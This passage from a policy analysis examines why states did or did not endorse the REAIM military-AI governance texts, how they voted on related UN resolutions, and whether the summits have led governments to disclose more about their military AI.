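The closest thing to an official American reason comes from the UN, where the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in November 2025. Its *Explanation of vote* rejects "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and warns of centralised control over American "warfighters", a violation of national sovereignty and harm to innovation. But it also says the United States welcomes engagement on the topic "outside the UN". REAIM is outside the UN and its texts are not binding, so the stated objection does not explain why the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text.

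The statement also calls the United States the "gold standard" for military AI. This may better explain why the country stayed out, since a government that believes this will see little to gain from a shared text. But officials wrote the statement to explain a UN vote three months earlier, so applying it to REAIM is an inference.

Outside analysts have inferred reasons from American domestic policy. Just Security pointed to the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, which mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism". It concluded that the administration has no interest in building international norms. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) linked the UN vote to President Donald Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI. Jin's article in Beijing Daily argued that Washington wants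 to protect its lead and avoid "transparency constraints".

A general dislike of international norm-building explains the US decision not to endorse the Pathways in A Coruña more plausibly than a fear of practical constraints does. The Pathways lets each government withhold whatever it considers sensitive, so endorsing it would not have forced the Pentagon to disclose anything. A dislike of norm-building would also account for the US vote at the UN and the end of work on the Political Declaration.

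### Why other states hesitated

Several unnamed delegates and attendees told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. They gave this as a reason for other countries' hesitation, not for the American decision. Horowitz and Kahn argued that governments unsure of their future relations with the great powers find it hard to sign principles that those powers might oppose.

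The lists support this only in part. Poland and the Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are all missing from the 2026 list. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed, as did Japan and South Korea, which depend on American forces. Denmark endorsed too, at a time when Europeans were worried, according to RSIS, about the possible annexation of Greenland, a Danish territory. The seven European NATO members missing from the 2026 list are fewer than a third of the 24 states in the 2023-only row, and strain within NATO is a poor explanation for the absence of Mongolia, Rwanda or Kuwait.

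Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Giacomo Persi Paoli, a colleague at the institute, had warned in Seoul that going "too fast, too soon" would put many countries off. This reluctance could explain decisions by states in any region, but it doesn't fit well with the rise in support for the Blueprint.

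### Do they object to the subject or to the forum?

Two UN resolutions sponsored by REAIM's founders help show whether a state objected only to the summits, since such a state should have been able to support both. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the General Assembly asked for states' views on military AI. In resolution 80/58 of December 2025, it arranged three days of informal talks.

| State | Blueprint (September 2024) | Resolution 79/239 (December 2024) | Resolution 80/58 (December 2025) | Pathways (February 2026) |
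|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Did not endorse | For | Neither against nor abstaining | Did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | For | Against | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Against | Against | Absent |

The UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the roll call in its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). It adopted the second by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions.

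**China** appears to object to the forum, or to particular texts, rather than to the subject. It voted for the first resolution three months after declining to endorse the Blueprint. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke at the talks that the second resolution created, as reported in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

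**The United States** supported the Blueprint and the first UN resolution in 2024, then opposed the second resolution and did not endorse the Pathways. The change of administration explains this much better than the choice of forum does, because the reversals at the UN and at the summits came within three months of each other.

Russia has stated its objections to both unusually clearly. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, criticised "non-inclusive" summits that leave out major developers of AI weapons, including Russia. The Russian delegation prefers the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission, which both work by consensus, so any participant can block a result. It also sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions.

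Russia's votes on separate paragraphs suggest that it objects more to the concept of responsible use than to the summits. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the committee debate, Russia's delegate called "responsible use" an exclusively Western approach. The delegate said Russia would vote against the paragraphs containing that idea but abstain on the two that promoted the summits. No state voted against either of those two.

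A missing endorsement does not necessarily mean that a state opposes the subject. India, for example, voted for both UN resolutions, though it recorded an objection to applying international human rights law to armed conflict (India, 2025).

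## Have the texts led states to disclose more about their military AI?

There is little sign that the texts have led states to disclose more about their military AI. Governments have published policies on military AI since 2023, but some of the most specific documents predate the summits or carry out older national plans. The clearest gain in openness came through the United Nations, where REAIM's founders sponsored a resolution that prompted 31 governments to submit written views.

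No REAIM body tracks what states do after endorsing the texts, so outsiders can only compare dates and look for documents that credit the summits. This is a weak test, because a ministry that publishes a policy soon after a summit may have started drafting it long before.

### What five governments have published

The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the 2026 text, so any effect on disclosure should be easiest to find in those countries. The United States and China are the main states that did not endorse the text.

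| State | What it has made public | Relation to REAIM |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy and ethical principles (June 2022); directive on dependable AI (November 2024) | The principles predate the summits, and the directive carries them out |
| Netherlands | Its approach to human control and testing (2025) | Written in reply to a UN request |
| South Korea | The existence of three defence offices for data and AI, set up in 2022, 2024 and 2025 | The first predates the summits |
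| United States | Ethical principles (2020); directive on autonomous weapons (January 2023); AI strategy (January 2026) | The first two predate the summits |
| China | Position paper on military AI (2021); Global AI Governance Initiative (2023); reply to the UN (2025) | The reply does not mention REAIM |

The British directive requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. It came out two months after Seoul, but that timing doesn't show that it resulted from the Blueprint, because its purpose was to put the principles of June 2022 into practice. It may even have influenced the Pathways to Action, which suggested a similar post more than a year later.

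In a reply published in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), South Korea described its offices for military AI, including the Defence Data and AI Committee, the defence ministry's highest decision-making body on the subject. The reply contains no information about the committee's decisions. In a separate paragraph, South Korea praised the summits as "an incubator for exchanging expertise", but it did not say that they led to the committee's creation.

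The Dutch reply in the same volume is more about policy. The Netherlands argues that no single level of human control suits every system, so commanders and designers must decide the level case by case, with testing before deployment. That would help a foreign diplomat understand Dutch thinking but be of little use to someone investigating a strike.

The United States published a fairly specific review procedure before any REAIM text existed. A Pentagon directive issued on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit in The Hague, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. China's much less specific reply to the UN recommends testing, risk assessment and human control, but identifies no Chinese weapon, review procedure or oversight body.

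These documents are about rules and institutions, and news of failures has tended to come from outsiders. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a US strike on a school during the Iran war that resembles the mistaken strike on the clinic. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from outdated data, and the people overseeing it missed the error. The paper's sources are a Bloomberg investigation and a UN fact-finding mission.

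Some governments share sensitive information with each other, but alliances seem to matter more than endorsements. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, and it can now train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. That goes far beyond the seminars and exchanges of lessons in the Pathways. Britain and Ukraine had both endorsed the Pathways, but a month later Britain announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, which had not endorsed them.

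### What the UN asked for, and who answered

Neither of the UN resolutions that grew out of the summits requires states to disclose anything. Resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It asks the Secretary-General to gather states' views on the opportunities and risks, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to list existing and proposed norms.

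The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) sent the request on 12 February 2025. By 11 April, 31 member states and the European Union had replied. That was a modest response, given how widely states had supported the resolution, but the replies were published in one volume, so anyone can compare national positions. The volume includes replies from China, Russia, India and Israel, but not from the United States.

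The replies also provide a rough test of whether endorsers are more forthcoming. Of the 57 states on the Dutch list for the Call to Action, 18 replied (32%), compared with 13 of the other 138 states that the UN asked (9%). Endorsement may not be the cause, because many endorsers are wealthy countries with advanced armed forces and arms control diplomats, and would probably have replied anyway.

A better argument for REAIM's influence is that, according to RSIS, the resolution incorporated key ideas from the summits. The governments then replied because the UN had asked them to. These steps are much easier to trace than a summit text's effect on a national policy.

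In the replies, "transparency" often means explainability, which a state can improve without telling other countries anything. Several states, for example, were concerned that complex AI systems are "black boxes".

The Secretary-General's summary lists transparency and confidence-building measures between governments as a subject for future talks. Chile wanted states to exchange good practices and lessons learned. Russia, which dismisses the summits, also favoured exchanging information, specifically on how states apply the guidelines on autonomous weapons that they agreed in 2019. It named a 2022 policy paper of its armed forces without describing the contents. But it objected to bringing "traceability" and "explainability" into the discussion, arguing that such terms politicise it.

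The Secretary-General encouraged states to develop transparency measures regionally and recommended a dedicated UN process. Some governments wanted a working group open to every state, while others thought it was the wrong time to create a new process.

### What the Geneva talks left unsettled

According to UNODA, Resolution 80/58 instead set up a three-day meeting open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as states, and asked for a written factual summary. The meeting took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026.

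The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gave states several opportunities to disclose information. Delegations were invited to describe national policies in the opening session, for three minutes each, and to share how they test AI systems. On the last morning they could present national projects and give demonstrations. The sessions on deployment and on proposed norms included transparency and confidence-building measures.

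The discussion of what to do next ended without consensus. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reported that participants considered options including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Experts described current military uses of AI, including the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran. The United States did not attend, so no American delegate was there to answer questions about the system.

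The campaign group Privacy International argued in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that human rights law already binds states throughout the life cycle of AI, in peace and in war. The point is useful, but a general duty to respect rights does not specify which test results a ministry must publish.

Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful. On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution providing for structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. States have yet to agree on what those dialogues should produce. Vestner and Cleobury think a single, permanent forum is possible, but expect the great powers' reluctance to make joint rules to hinder it.

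### Money and reporting

The criticism that the summits lack resources applies to disclosure too. RSIS pointed out in 2025 that only a few countries can carry out legal reviews of new weapons. States that have no review method cannot share one, so training and money would do more to help them disclose than better wording in the summit texts would.

RSIS proposed working groups on particular issues, each led by one of the Seoul summit's five co-hosts. It also proposed that endorsers pay to extend the work of GC REAIM, and suggested funding some of the work regionally because governments may be more willing to pay for institutions they can influence.

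Reporting would be much less demanding than verification. A questionnaire asking each endorser what it had published since the last summit would take a ministry a few days to complete, and a blank answer would be informative. Military secrecy is an understandable reason for the lack of verification, but a weaker reason for the lack of any reporting.

The British case gives the critics some support. Britain endorsed all three texts and plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Yet in October 2026 Cole and Wilkinson were still calling for mandatory testing and "transparency around implementation".

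### Whether companies have too much influence

Governments need companies' help to disclose much about military AI, but they may give those companies too much say over the rules. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) call this regulatory capture, where consultation with an industry turns into undue influence over policy. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) argues that keeping the final vote for states is not enough protection, and that officials also have to understand the technology well enough to judge what companies tell them.

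Microsoft, which sells cloud computing to armed forces, illustrates the concern. It was the only company whose reply appeared in the Secretary-General's 2025 report, and one of its directors was listed as a speaker in Geneva. It also collaborated on voluntary guidelines for companies, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN human rights office launched at the A Coruña summit. Before the launch, the two bodies held a closed-door meeting with industry representatives, according to UNIDIR (2026).

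None of this proves undue influence. Microsoft may be prominent mainly because other firms did not reply, and people speak more frankly in private. But a company has an obvious interest in guidelines that let it keep test results confidential, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone privately argued for such guidelines.

*International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* (Arguello, 2026) recommends that states consider auditability and incident communication when they buy military AI. This is best done before signing, while the buyer can still refuse the contract. A ministry that buys a system without the right to inspect it may later have no information to give its own auditors or other states.

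### Do shared terms and voluntary exchanges lead to firmer rules?

South Korea argued in its reply to the UN that binding rules are premature while states lack a shared understanding of what responsible military AI means. It wants governance to proceed step by step through dialogue. Other states suggested that voluntary principles could later become the basis of legal commitments.

Some evidence suggests that REAIM's vocabulary has spread. The Blueprint's call for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" reappears almost word for word in the Dutch reply and in the Secretary-General's summary. Other similarities are less convincing evidence. NDTV reported that India's ambassador told the Geneva meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". The Blueprint uses similar language, but the 2019 guidelines on autonomous weapons already contained nearly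 the same words.

Voluntary exchange has grown too. South Korea funded a series of UN dialogues in 2025 at which states could share knowledge, according to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*. The regional REAIM consultations that year led to a report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, which UNIDIR released in A Coruña and describes as presenting existing national policies and best practices. The report is probably the summit process's most direct contribution to openness, since the consultations supplied much of its material.

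Reporting on conventional arms shows that the gradual approach can work. In 1991 the UN General Assembly created a register to which states could voluntarily report their imports and exports of tanks, warships and other major weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 adopted the register's categories and made annual reports compulsory for its members. But that took more than twenty years, even though tanks and warships are easy to count. States have no agreed unit for counting targeting software, and armed forces may replace the software several times before diplomats agree on a unit.

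The case for patience would be stronger if endorsers began to publish information about their military AI that similar non-endorsers withheld, and credited the summits for the change. For example, South Korea could publish how its new committee reviews a system, or the Netherlands could describe an AI failure and what its forces learned from it. Both governments could do so at the dialogues in 2027 and 2028.
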